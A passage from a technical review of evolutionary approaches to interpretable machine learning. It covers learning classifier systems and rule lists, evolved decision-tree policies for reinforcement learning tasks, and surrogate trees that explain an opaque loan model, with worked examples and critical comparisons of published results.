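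The clearest remaining gap is goals that can't be scored one branch at a time. Dynamic programming works because a tree's total error is the sum of the errors in its left and right branches. Suppose the bank instead wants the tree whose decisions its loan officers can predict most reliably. That score depends on the whole tree, so there is no way to find the best left half without knowing the right. An evolutionary algorithm could use the score directly, but somebody would have to measure it, or get a decent estimate, for hundreds or thousands of trees.

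## Evolving sets of rules: learning classifier systems

A decision tree puts every applicant through the same first test, whereas each rule in a set can test different facts. One rule can cover people who have missed payments, for example, and another people who want small sums. Learning classifier systems are evolutionary algorithms that learn such rules from data. They date from the 1970s, and Zhou and colleagues present them as a leading example of evolution's advantage over greedy learning. They are also a good test of the claim that evolved models are readable, since a trained system may hold hundreds of rules.

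### One rule or a whole set

Learning classifier systems have two main designs. In the Michigan style, each individual is one rule and the whole population is the model, so a population of 2,000 gives the bank's analysts one model with up to 2,000 rules. In the Pittsburgh style, each individual is a complete rule set, so a population of 100 contains 100 competing models, and the analysts keep one. The styles are named after the universities where John Holland (Michigan) and Stephen Smith and Kenneth De Jong (Pittsburgh) developed them.

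A Michigan-style system can learn from one record at a time and quickly finds out which rules are good. But its rules compete to reproduce, even though the model needs them to cover different cases. A Pittsburgh-style system scores the whole set, which is what the analysts want, and can include the number of rules in the score. Each score takes more computation, though, because it requires a pass through the data with every rule in the set, and a good rule can disappear along with a bad set. *EVOTER* (2022) describes a recent system that evolves whole sets. It reports performance similar to that of opaque models and suggests that users could edit the rules by hand to remove a bias.

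### Eight rules for 64 rows

The standard test problem is the six-bit multiplexer. The first two input bits are an address that selects one of the four data bits that follow, and the correct output is the value of the selected bit. For the input 00 1010, the address 00 selects the first data bit, so the output is 1.

A full truth table has 64 rows. Eight rules state the same function if the symbol # stands for "either value":

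| Address | Rule for output 0 | Rule for output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 0### | 00 1### |
| 01 | 01 #0## | 01 #1## |
| 10 | 10 ##0# | 10 ##1# |
| 11 | 11 ###0 | 11 ###1 |

Each rule leaves three bits open and so covers 2³ = 8 rows, and eight times eight is 64.

As with XOR, a greedy tree learner gains nothing by splitting on the address bits, even though they matter most. A tree that tests the address first needs only seven splits, but the learner starts with a data bit because that split reduces Gini impurity by 0.031.

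### A learning cycle in XCS

XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995, is the best-known Michigan-style system. Here is what it does with the input 00 1010:

1. **Matching.** XCS compares the input with the condition of every rule. The conditions 00 1### and 0# 1### match, but 01 #1## doesn't.
2. **Covering.** If nothing matches, XCS makes a new rule by copying the input, changing some of the bits to # and attaching an answer. The population starts empty, so this is where the first rules come from.
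3. **Prediction.** Every rule carries a forecast of the reward for its answer, which is typically 1,000 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each possible answer, XCS averages the forecasts of the matching rules that propose it, weighted by fitness. Suppose two rules propose the answer 1, one with a forecast of 1,000 and a fitness of 0.8, the other with a forecast of 750 and a fitness of 0.2. The average is 950. XCS normally gives the answer with the highest average, but during training it sometimes picks one at random to learn more about it.
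4. **Fitness from accuracy.** Once the reward arrives, XCS moves the forecasts of the rules behind the chosen answer towards it. It also updates each rule's average error and, from that, its fitness.
5. **Genetic step.** From time to time, XCS picks two parents among the rules that gave this answer to this input, favouring the fitter ones. It copies them, applies crossover and mutation, and adds the offspring to the population. If the population is now too large, it deletes other rules.
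6. **Subsumption.** If 00 1### has proved accurate, it absorbs narrower rules with the same answer, such as 00 1#1#, and XCS counts them as extra copies of the general rule.

The fourth step was Wilson's main innovation. Earlier systems favoured rules that earned high rewards, which let overgeneral rules spread. XCS favours rules whose reward is predictable. In the usual version, a rule with average error ε has accuracy

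κ = 1 if ε < ε₀, and otherwise κ = α(ε/ε₀)^(−ν)

and its fitness moves towards its share of the total accuracy of the rules that gave the same answer. Common settings are ε₀ = 10, α = 0.1 and ν = 5. The rule "0# 1### gives 1" is right 75% of the time, so its forecast settles near 750 and its average error near 375. Its accuracy is then about one billionth, while "00 1### gives 1" has an accuracy of 1.

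The pressure toward general rules comes from the genetic step, not the formula. A rule with more # symbols matches more inputs and gets more chances to reproduce, so among equally accurate rules the more general ones spread.

The formula also counts rules that are always wrong as fully accurate. For example, the rule "00 1### gives 0" always earns a reward of zero, which XCS can predict perfectly. A complete XCS solution to the six-bit problem therefore has 16 rules, half of them always wrong. UCS, a later, related system designed for labelled data, credits rules only for correct answers.

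### Why the vote is hard to read

The six-bit problem has eight perfect rules besides the eight in the table. One is "0# 11## gives 1". The address must be 00 or 01, and both of the bits it could select are 1, so the output is always 1. This rule also covers eight rows, and no single rule in the table can absorb it because it overlaps two of them. The extra rules add nothing to the model, but a system that evaluates rules one at a time has no basis for removing them.

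Noise makes this much worse. Suppose people repay 80% of loans. If a meaningless rule predicts repayment and matches only four past loans, there is a 41% chance that all four were repaid, which would make the rule look perfectly accurate. A large population can accumulate hundreds of such rules, along with new offspring that XCS has barely tested.

To make a prediction, most systems combine all the rules that match. Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)*, write the general form as

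f(x) = Σₖ mₖ(x) γₖ fₖ(x)

where mₖ(x) is 1 if rule k matches the input x and 0 if it doesn't, γₖ is the rule's weight, and fₖ(x) is its own prediction. Say an applicant matches three rules. "Debt over $5,000: default" has a weight of 0.3, "More than four years in the job: repaid" has 0.45, and "No missed payments and a sum under $10,000: repaid" has 0.25. The model predicts repayment by 0.70 to 0.30. An analyst who reads only the first rule would expect the opposite. With 40 matching rules, she can read every one of them and still not be able to do the sum in her head.

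The alternative to voting is to use only the matching rule that performed best on the training data. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) contrasts this simpler scheme with voting, which may be more accurate and robust. The simpler scheme gives each applicant one reason, though the analyst still has to know which other rules that rule outranked.

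### Cutting the rule set down

The simplest remedy is rule compaction, a clean-up after training. One version deletes rules one at a time, weakest first, and restores a rule only if accuracy on the training data falls without it. This removes many unnecessary rules, but it can't replace ten mediocre rules with a good one that the search never found.

Pittsburgh-style systems can include the size of the rule set in the fitness score instead. Zhou and colleagues mention one way to do this, minimum description length, which adds the number of bits needed to write down the rules to the number needed to list the records they get wrong. Naming one record among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a rule that takes 30 bits to write has to correct more than three errors to lower the total. A learner called CLASSY uses minimum description length to build rule lists without evolution.

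Two newer systems combine the two styles by evolving single rules in one phase and choosing a small set of them in another. The first, SupRB, predicts numbers. *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System* (2022) compared it with XCSF, a version of XCS that also predicts numbers, on four real datasets. XCSF had significantly lower errors on two datasets and SupRB on one, but SupRB's rule sets were smaller, even after XCSF's were compacted. In a wider comparison, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2025) again found that SupRB's models were substantially smaller, without significantly larger errors.

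The other system, HEROS, treats accuracy and size as separate goals and keeps a Pareto front of rule sets. *Phase-Alternation and Tree-Initialization to Facilitate Interpretable Rule-based Machine Learning* (Lipschutz-Villa, Bandhey and colleagues, 2026) extends HEROS by taking the first rules from 80 quickly trained decision trees. The extended system also alternates between the two phases, so the user can stop it at any point or run it for longer.

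HEROS can return the set with the best training accuracy, or it can evaluate every set on the front and return the one that does best on the test data. The second option gives much smaller sets, but its scores are inflated because the test data are also used to choose the set. Lipschutz-Villa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the first option as the fairer comparison.

### HEROS against a greedy learner

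They compared HEROS with RIPPER, a greedy rule learner from 1995, and BioHEL, an evolutionary system that works broadly like RIPPER. BioHEL evolves one rule, removes the records it covers, and starts again on the rest. They ran each method 200 times on each of 11 simulated datasets. Six imitate genetic studies with 100 gene variants, one to four of which affect a noisy outcome. The other five are multiplexers of increasing size.

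The table shows average balanced accuracy on unseen data for eight of the datasets, with the number of rules in brackets. The HEROS figures are for the extended version, with the rule set chosen by training accuracy.

| Simulated data | Best possible | HEROS | RIPPER | BioHEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variant matters | 84% | 82.7% (68) | 81.8% (6) | 63.5% (76) |
| Four variants, effects add up | 94% | 92.4% (171) | 90.6% (14) | 85.7% (56) |
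| Two variants act jointly | 82% | 79.5% (219) | 54.1% (2) | 59.6% (81) |
| Three variants act jointly | 65% | 49.8% (210) | 49.8% (1) | 49.9% (92) |
| 6-bit multiplexer | 100% | 100% (8) | 100% (5) | 100% (6) |
| 20-bit multiplexer | 100% | 94.0% (120) | 99.6% (25) | 100% (31) |
| 37-bit multiplexer | 100% | 56.8% (239) | 79.9% (43) | 99.5% (61) |
| 70-bit multiplexer | 100% | 52.5% (363) | 50.8% (4) | 97.3% (133) |

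On the six-bit problem, HEROS found exactly the eight ideal rules in all 200 runs, taking about two minutes per run. RIPPER and BioHEL were also always right, but RIPPER found the smallest possible set in only 27 runs and BioHEL in only 48.

HEROS looks less readable on the noisy data. When a single variant matters, about three rules should be enough, but HEROS used 68 on average. RIPPER scored less than a point lower with six rules, and took seconds instead of half an hour. RIPPER's count is lower partly because it writes rules for only one class and gives everyone else a default answer. An applicant who gets the default might therefore receive no better reason than "no rule matched". Doubling RIPPER's count to allow for the other class would still give only twelve rules, which people could memorize, unlike HEROS's 68. Choosing the HEROS model on the test data reduced its count to 24.

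HEROS has a real advantage where two variants act jointly. It comes within three points of the best possible score, while RIPPER does little better than chance, for the same reason that greedy trees fail on XOR. An exact method would probably do well here too, but the study doesn't include one. Each variant has three possible values, so 100 variants give 200 yes-or-no features, and a tree of depth four can separate all nine combinations of the two interacting variants. With 1,600 records, a problem of this size is within the limits that van der Linden and colleagues found for exact trees.

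The 70-bit multiplexer is better evidence for using evolutionary search. It needs a tree seven levels deep over 70 features, which is probably too much for an exact search, and RIPPER fails on it. BioHEL reached 97.3% with 133 rules, close to the ideal 128 for a set without a default rule, but took 25 hours per run. Multiplexers contain no noise, though, and BioHEL did badly on most of the noisy data. HEROS is instead weak on clean data. It can recover on the 20-bit and 37-bit problems if the user raises a setting that puts more weight on accuracy, but the user has to know in advance that the data is clean.

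The comparison did not directly include ExSTraCS, an older Michigan-style system designed for biomedical data. In earlier tests, it matched BioHEL's accuracy on multiplexers of up to 20 bits but needed far more rules. Schönberner and colleagues report that HEROS outperformed ExSTraCS on the noisy genetic data, in some cases with a tenth as many rules.

### Rules for sleep stages

Simulated genes are useful for testing because the correct answer is known, but real biomedical data is needed to show whether the rules work in practice. Schönberner and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hamouda, Rejeb and Ben Said on sleep staging, which means labelling patients' overnight recordings by sleep phase. The researchers combined XCS and UCS with several ordinary classifiers and reached 89.2% accuracy. They present the readable rules as an advantage for sleep specialists.

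The 89.2% is the result for a stacked ensemble, in which another model learns to combine the classifiers' outputs. A specialist can read the rules from XCS and UCS, but these supply only some of the inputs to the final decision. If the other classifiers' outputs override theirs, the rules explain a prediction that the system didn't make. The figure is therefore evidence that evolved rules can contribute to an accurate system, but much weaker evidence that they can explain its predictions.

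### Exact rule lists

The most obvious rival for short rules is CORELS, which is designed to find the best possible rule list. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues describe it in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). In a rule list, the first matching rule decides, so there is no voting. Their example predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It answers yes for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anybody with more than three priors, and no for everyone else. They found it about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary tool that some American courts use.

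CORELS minimises the error rate plus a fixed penalty per rule, using branch and bound as exact tree learners do. This method suits rule lists especially well because later rules can't change the decisions of earlier ones. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the best list so far scores 0.20. An unfinished list of three rules that already gets 18% of all the records wrong will score at least 0.21, so CORELS discards it and every list that begins the same way. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS continues only with the more accurate one.

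On datasets with thousands of records and hundreds of candidate conditions, CORELS usually found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. It can take much longer when there are more candidates. In *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (2025), CORELS took 3.04 seconds on a set of voting records with 4,553 candidates and 0.17 seconds with 61, with 97.0% accuracy both times. The proof covers only lists made from the candidates supplied, so a poor choice of candidates can still exclude the best list. For larger datasets, *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) searches a sample of the records instead of finding the exact best list, and guarantees a limit on how far the result can be from the best.

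*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) is the newest large comparison of rule learners. It tuned each method with the same budget on 42 public datasets and scored it by macro-F1, which rewards finding the members of each class without false alarms and counts every class equally. CORELS scored 65.9, RIPPER 66.6, CLASSY 68.6, CART 73.5 and a random forest 77.8. GradTree, the gradient-trained tree that did well in its creators' tests, came last with 62.2.

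These scores probably understate how well CORELS can perform. It was designed for two classes and categorical features, whereas some of the datasets have up to 11 classes and many have numeric features. The benchmark also does not require the models to be the same size. The scores still matter for interpreting the HEROS results, because RIPPER was the only non-evolutionary method compared with HEROS, and on ordinary data RIPPER is seven points behind CART.

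Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested no evolutionary learner and Lipschutz-Villa and colleagues tested no exact one, so neither study shows which is better, but other comparisons give some evidence. Schönberner and colleagues describe work by Pätzel and colleagues in which the best genetic algorithm for whole rule sets beat XCSF and came close to CART, with similarly compact models. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) found no significant difference in test accuracy between β4-UCS, a modern version of UCS, and a random forest or XGBoost. However, the random forest's lead was close to significant (p = 0.059), and the rivals ran on default settings. In *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025), rules trained by gradient descent were simpler overall than genetically optimised ones on 40 datasets,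 once the count included the conditions inside each rule.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez generated 100 rules at random, learned only their weights, and beat every published gradient-trained rule learner they tested. Better search still helped most of the methods, but weighting accounted for much of the performance. This is a bigger problem for the evolutionary argument than any of the rankings above, because evolution's supposed strength is finding good rules. If sensibly weighted mediocre rules do nearly as well, better search has less to offer, at least for accuracy.

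The search still matters for readability, because a hundred weighted rules are as hard to follow as any other large vote. A small version of their own system, FLARE, with about 33 rules scored 74.0, slightly above CART, but a reader has to add up the points from every rule that applies. In a CORELS list, a single rule decides each application. The bank's analysts should try CORELS first, since it takes minutes, and move to weighted or evolved rules only if the short list predicts repayment noticeably worse.

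## Evolving readable control policies

Each of the bank's old loan records included the right answer, "repaid" or "defaulted". Someone programming a machine to steer itself usually has no such answers, because nobody can say which action was best at a given instant, and a bad action may not cause damage until seconds later. Reinforcement learning deals with problems of this kind. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. It runs in a simulator and collects rewards, and the learning algorithm tries to raise the total reward. One complete run is called an episode.

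The standard toy problem is cart-pole, in which a cart on a short track carries a hinged pole. Fifty times a second, the policy receives four numbers (the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω) and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It earns one point per step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track, up to 500 points. A policy that averages at least 475 over 100 episodes has solved the task.

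### Why control suits evolution

The greedy and exact tree learners described so far count errors on labelled records, so they can't learn without labels. Neural policies can, using policy gradients. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that turned out well more likely. The most popular version is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Policy gradients don't work directly on an ordinary tree, because its hard branches have no useful gradient.

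An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each tree, such as its average reward over a few episodes. However, every candidate has to run in the simulator, usually several times because episodes vary.

### From a list of integers to a tree

*Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees* (Custode and Iacca, 2020) uses one algorithm in an outer loop to evolve the tests in the tree and another in an inner loop to determine the action at each leaf.

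The outer loop uses grammatical evolution, a form of genetic programming that dates from 1998. Each candidate is a list of integers, and a grammar turns the list into a program. In the simpler cart-pole grammar, a condition compares one of the four inputs with a constant, and each branch below it is either a leaf or another condition. Wherever there is a choice, the program takes the next integer, divides it by the number of options and uses the remainder. Suppose the integers at the first three choices are 47, 18 and 427:

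- There are four inputs, and 47 divided by 4 leaves 3. Counting from 0, option 3 is ω.
- There are two comparisons, and 18 divided by 2 leaves 0, which means "less than".
- There are 168 possible constants for ω, and 427 divided by 168 leaves 91, which selects 0.074.

The first condition is therefore ω < 0.074. The next integer decides whether its "yes" branch ends in a leaf or splits again.

The grammar lets the user specify in advance what a readable test looks like. *Rule-based Evolutionary Bayesian Learning* (2022) uses the same technique to write rules for a statistical model. The drawback is that small mutations can have large effects. If a changed integer turns a leaf into a split, all the later integers change meaning. A list that runs out before the tree is complete gets a fitness of −1,000.

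### Filling in the leaves

Each leaf stores one value per action, a forecast of the reward to come. The inner loop, Q-learning, corrects these values while the tree runs. After action a earns a reward r and the system moves to a state that belongs to another leaf (or the same one), the update is

Q(leaf, a) ← (1 − α) Q(leaf, a) + α [r + γ max Q(next leaf, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available at the next leaf. For cart-pole, the learning rate α is 0.001 and the discount γ, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.9. The tree normally takes the action with the highest value, but picks at random one time in 20.

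One of the best trees from this process has two splits. It pushes left if ω < 0.074 and θ < 0.022, and otherwise pushes right. The table shows what the tree does when the pole starts out leaning 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) to the right, calculated with the simulator's standard equations of motion.

| Step | θ | ω | ω < 0.074? | θ < 0.022? | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.000 | yes | no | right |
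| 2 | 0.030 | −0.283 | yes | no | right |
| 3 | 0.024 | −0.566 | yes | no | right |
| 4 | 0.013 | −0.851 | yes | yes | left |
| 5 | −0.004 | −0.554 | yes | yes | left |
| 6 | −0.015 | −0.263 | yes | yes | left |
| 7 | −0.020 | 0.025 | yes | yes | left |
| 8 | −0.020 | 0.311 | no | – | right |

Pushing right moves the cart under the leaning pole, which swings back to the left. The tree then pushes left four times to slow the swing, and after step 8 it alternates between left and right.

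Now suppose this is a training run and the leaf used at step 1 has values of 0.2 for left and 0.6 for right. The push right earns one point and leads back to the same leaf, so the new value for right is 0.999 × 0.6 + 0.001 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.60094.

That change is tiny and carries little information. Cart-pole gives one point per step whichever way the cart moves, and the pseudocode in Custode's doctoral thesis handles the step on which the pole falls like any other. The action with the highest starting value in a leaf therefore tends to keep the highest value. Custode and Iacca acknowledge that on this easy task they rely on the random starting values, which Q-learning only fine-tunes. Offspring inherit the integers but not the leaf values, so each new tree starts with new random ones.

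### Scores and episode counts

Custode and Iacca ran the method ten times on each of three tasks. In mountain car, a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. Every step subtracts a point, so the pass mark is negative, at −110. In lunar lander, the policy gets eight inputs and controls three engines, and the pass mark is 200. They tried trees that test one input per split and trees that test a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last column is the product of population size, number of generations and episodes per tree.

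| Task and type of split | Runs solved | Mean score | Best tree | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, one input | 10 of 10 | 497.3 | 500 (2 splits) | 200,000 |
| Cart-pole, weighted sum | 9 of 10 | 495.7 | 500 (1 split) | 100,000 |
| Mountain car, one input | 7 of 10 | −108.2 | −101.7 (6 splits) | 2 million |
| Mountain car, weighted sum | 5 of 10 | −110.3 | −106.0 (2 splits) | 4 million |
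| Lunar lander, weighted sum | 10 of 10 | 246.1 | 272.1 (4 splits) | up to 10 million |

The fourth row includes two trees that the researchers repaired by hand. A late Q-learning update had flipped the preferred action at one leaf, and the unrepaired trees never got the car out of the valley.

The best trees match the best neural policies on cart-pole, where both score 500, and beat them on mountain car, where the best network that Custode and Iacca list scored −104.6. On lunar lander, the best tree scored between the two best networks, which scored 278 and 266. Many of the other networks scored much lower. Six of these scored between 200.2 and 201.5, probably because their programmers stopped training once the networks passed 200, so their scores don't show how well a network can do.

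The lunar lander trees are also harder to read than their four splits suggest, because each split weighs eight inputs, for a total of 32 weights. Custode and Iacca found no settings that produced satisfactory trees with one input per split.

When they removed Q-learning and let evolution choose the actions too, only six in ten lunar lander runs succeeded, down from ten in ten. Mountain car showed no significant difference. On cart-pole, the one-input trees scored the maximum of 500 in training but averaged only 471 on new episodes. Custode and Iacca compare this to overfitting, because the trees hadn't learned the value of the states they reached. But cart-pole's rewards carry little information. The loss of Q-learning's random actions may matter more, because a tree that has to survive one random push in 20 during training can't depend on a lucky sequence.

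Adding Q-learning can also worsen performance. *Reinforced Linear Genetic Programming* (2026) evolves programs written as lists of instructions, and adding Q-learning cut the average best cart-pole score from 466 to 213.

The same group has extended the method to harder settings. *A co-evolutionary approach to interpretable reinforcement learning* (Custode and Iacca, 2021) handles actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For Atari games, where the input is an image, *Interpretable pipelines* (Custode and Iacca, 2022) evolves one readable model to extract features and another to act on them. This did about as well as opaque models, but performance dropped when the game skipped frames at random.

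### Formulas evolved inside a learned model

Millions of episodes can't be run on a real gas turbine, where one bad policy could wreck the machine. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, therefore train neural networks on recorded data to predict how the system responds to each action, and evolve policies using those predictions. For cart-pole, they use 10,000 recorded steps. Testing 1,000 formulas from 1,000 starting states in each of 1,000 generations then takes about a billion simulated runs.

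Their policies are formulas that output an action. A formula's complexity is a weighted count of its parts: 1 for each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 for each division and 5 for each "if". For mountain car, a formula of complexity 1 gets the car up the hill by pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving. Longer formulas get it there faster, with a median penalty of 41.8 inside the model, compared with 41.0 for a neural policy trained on the same model.

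The neural policy was usually slightly better inside the model, but the median formula beat it on the true cart-pole dynamics from complexity 11 upwards. Formulas of that length also beat it on an "industrial benchmark" that imitates the delays, noise and hidden states of a real plant. Hein and colleagues conclude that the neural policies had learned to exploit errors in the model, which short formulas are too restricted to do. This is a good reason to use simple policies when the simulator is imperfect, though simple policies found by other search methods should benefit too.

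### A factory's order book

In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, Genetti, Longobardi and Iacca (2025) apply Custode and Iacca's method to an industrial problem and give every method they compare the same budget of 5,000 simulations.

In the first problem, a fictional company decides which of 100 orders to outsource. The evolved trees' average earnings on the three order lists ranged from 7,663 to 7,713, not significantly different from a PPO network's. Outsourcing everything would earn 7,000. A genetic algorithm that made all 100 decisions directly earned 7,807 to 7,866, but it has to be rerun whenever the list changes, while a tree can handle each new order as it arrives.

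The second problem is to set priorities for an Italian manufacturer of laser-cutting machines so that all the orders are finished as soon as possible. The first four datasets are artificial, and the fifth contains 345 real orders. The table gives the average number of days taken to finish all the orders, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Evolved tree with Q-learning | Evolved tree without it | PPO network | Random search | Earliest due date first |
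|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All machines | 454.8 | 451.7 | 451.7 | 452.6 | 462 |
| LT7 family | 439.1 | 436.2 | 436.8 | 436.9 | 445 |
| LT8 family | 460.9 | 457.7 | 457.4 | 458.2 | 461 |
| Annual plan | 489.5 | 475.4 | 478.5 | 518.6 | 482 |
| Real orders | 1,737 | 1,565 | 1,873 | 2,055 | 1,510 |

Genetti and colleagues describe their method's results as competitive and sometimes better. That is generous, because the method lost to random search on three of the five datasets and to the simpler evolved trees on all five. It beat the neural network on the real orders, but the winner there was "earliest due date first", a rule that needs no learning and that anybody can understand.

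The small budget may explain part of this. If each tree used ten simulations, as in cart-pole, the method could try only 500 trees. Q-learning helped on lunar lander, where each tree could learn from up to 1,000 episodes.

### BASIL's short rule lists

*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves ordered rule lists without an inner loop. As in CORELS, the first matching rule determines the output. The fitness score subtracts a penalty for each condition. BASIL keeps an archive with a separate place for each combination of length and typical threshold, so short lists don't compete with long ones.

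On cart-pole, a typical run found a one-rule policy with a perfect score in under four seconds. A deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the values, took 63 seconds to reach the same score. Shahnazari and colleagues also report higher scores than the network's on mountain car (−88.7 against −108.2) and on acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum (−75.1 against −94.2). These figures come from single runs, and the mountain car network had only just passed the −110 mark.

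The speed comparison reverses when measured in episodes. BASIL ran 200 policies for five episodes each in every generation, so five generations took about 5,000 episodes, while the network needed 360. Evolution was faster only because simulating a cart takes almost no time, whereas training a network is slower. On a physical cart, where a full episode lasts ten seconds, 360 episodes would take up to an hour, 5,000 up to 14 hours, and Custode and Iacca's 200,000 up to 23 days.

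### Imitating a network, or training the tree directly

An engineer who has already trained a neural policy can fit a readable one to its decisions. Hein and colleagues tried the simplest version, evolving formulas to reproduce a network's actions. These formulas did nearly as well as directly evolved ones on mountain car, did clearly worse on cart-pole and failed badly on the industrial benchmark. A likely reason is that the training states all came from the network's own runs. After one small mistake, the formula is in a state the data doesn't cover, and the mistakes add up.

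VIPER, a method from 2018, addresses this problem. It fits a tree to the network's decisions, runs the tree, and records what the network would do in the states the tree reached. It then adds these records to the data and fits a new tree. It also gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters more. A state where the network assigns 9.0 to the best action and 2.0 to the worst gets 70 times the weight of one where it assigns 9.0 and 8.9. The fitting uses an ordinary greedy learner, because the network has supplied the missing labels.

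VIPER's trees are meant to be simple enough for a program to verify, which doesn't guarantee that a person can read them. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020), Dhebar, Deb and colleagues say only that such trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes on cart-pole and some toy games. Their own method combines the two approaches by evolving a small tree with formulas as splits to imitate a network, then pruning it and evolving the coefficients again for reward. Even before the pruning and the second round of evolution, a mountain car tree that disagreed with the network in about 8% of states reached the goal in 99.8% of episodes. The tree was slow, though, and scored −129 when Custode and Iacca tested it. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023) also imitates deep networks with shallow trees, and compares three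 ways of generating the training data.

The other rival method trains the tree with gradients. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses PPO to train soft trees, in which each split sends a state partly left and partly right, and then hardens the splits. Hardening can ruin the policy. Custode and Iacca measured scores of 389 for the published cart-pole tree and −78 for a lunar lander rule list. But a revised cart-pole tree from the same lead author scored 500 with three splits after simplification.

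SYMPOL, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), avoids the hardening step by combining PPO with the straight-through operator that GradTree uses. The tree has hard splits throughout training, so the user gets the same tree that earned the rewards.

None of the evolutionary studies compares its method with VIPER or SYMPOL, although Genetti and colleagues and Shahnazari and colleagues both published after them. A network can supply labels and the straight-through operator can supply a usable gradient, so the lack of labels and gradients is a weaker argument for evolution than it first appears. Evolution still needs no trained network, can search over almost any form of policy, and can include the policy's size in the score. These advantages may be enough to justify choosing it if simulation takes little compute. If episodes are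 hard to obtain, training a network and then imitating it seems better, unless a good model of the system is available.

### Checking a policy by reading it

The two-split cart-pole tree scores perfectly over 500 steps, but it never tests the cart's position, so a reader can see that nothing in the policy keeps the cart on the track. When Custode and Iacca extended the episodes to 10,000 steps, this tree lasted 3,272 steps on average. Eight of the ten weighted-sum trees lasted the full 10,000 every time.

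The best weighted-sum tree pushes right when

0.274x + 0.543v + 0.904θ + 0.559ω > 0.169

and otherwise left. With the pole upright and everything still, the two sides are equal at x = 0.169/0.274, so the cart should settle about 0.62 metres to the right of centre. Custode and Iacca tried five values of the constant and found that the resting point moved as this reasoning predicts. An engineer who wants the cart in the middle can set the constant to zero. It would be much harder to find the right number to change in a neural network.

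BASIL's mountain car policy shows how much a careful reading can turn up. It has five rules and a default:

1. If v > 0, accelerate right.
2. If x is between 0.30 and 0.60 and v > −0.07, accelerate left.
3. If x > 0.30, accelerate right.
4. If x < 0.60, accelerate left.
5. If v > −0.03, accelerate right.
6. Otherwise, accelerate left.

The fifth rule and the default can never apply, because every position is either above 0.30 or below 0.60. The third rule applies only if the car is high on the right-hand slope and moving left at top speed, which should hardly ever happen. The remaining rules push the car in the direction it is moving, which is the same policy that Hein and colleagues wrote with a single variable.

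This also casts doubt on the reported score of −88.7. Custode and Iacca's experiments without Q-learning produced a mountain car tree with only one split. That tree could hardly have worked any other way, and it averaged −119 over 100 episodes.

People can misread even a very short policy. BASIL's cart-pole rule pushes right if θ > −0.02 and ω > −0.30. Shahnazari and colleagues say it acts when the pole's angular velocity, ω, is positive, but the printed threshold also lets it push right while the pole is swinging left.

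In all these studies, only the researchers who had evolved the policies read them. Hein and colleagues argue that plant experts would find short formulas easier to trust and check, but they didn't test this. Genetti and colleagues suggest an interface that would let experts adjust a tree's thresholds, and leave a comparison with the company's own planners to future work.

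## Extracting one readable tree from an opaque model

VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy, using the network's decisions as labels. The same approach works for an ordinary classifier. The auditor would use it to build her global surrogate, a small tree fitted to the loan model's predictions for 1,000 old applications.

Greedy and exact tree learners can also do this task, because the opaque model's recorded answers can be used as ordinary training labels. Evolution is therefore justified only if it produces better trees or a better choice of trees.

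### Evolving a tree from a model's answers

Evans, Xue and Zhang (2019), in *What's inside the black-box?*, use genetic programming. They train the opaque model on real data and save its predictions for the same records. The evolutionary algorithm then uses the records with these predictions instead of the true labels. If the bank's model wrongly declines everyone who has just changed jobs, the auditor wants a tree that makes the same mistake, because a tree that corrected it would predict repayment better but describe the model less accurately.

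Mei (2021), in *Towards Better Explainable AI Through Genetic Programming*, adds that the trees are strongly typed. Each slot accepts only one kind of part, so crossover can swap a threshold for another threshold but not for a branch.

Every tree gets two scores. One is its number of splits, and the other is its weighted F1, which measures how well it reproduces the model's predictions. For a single class, such as "decline",

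F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of the tree's declines that the model also declined, and the recall R is the share of the model's declines that the tree found. Weighted F1 averages this over the classes in proportion to their size.

The weighting can hide a bad explanation when one class is rare. Suppose the loan model approves 900 of the 1,000 applications and declines 100. A tree with no splits that approves every application has an F1 of 0.95 for approvals and 0 for declines, which gives a weighted F1 of 0.85. That score looks respectable, but the tree gets all 100 declines wrong, and those are the decisions the auditor most wants to understand.

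The search needs only one query per record, however long it runs. An example in the notes to the code uses 100 trees and 50 generations, which means checking about 5,000 trees against the same stored predictions.

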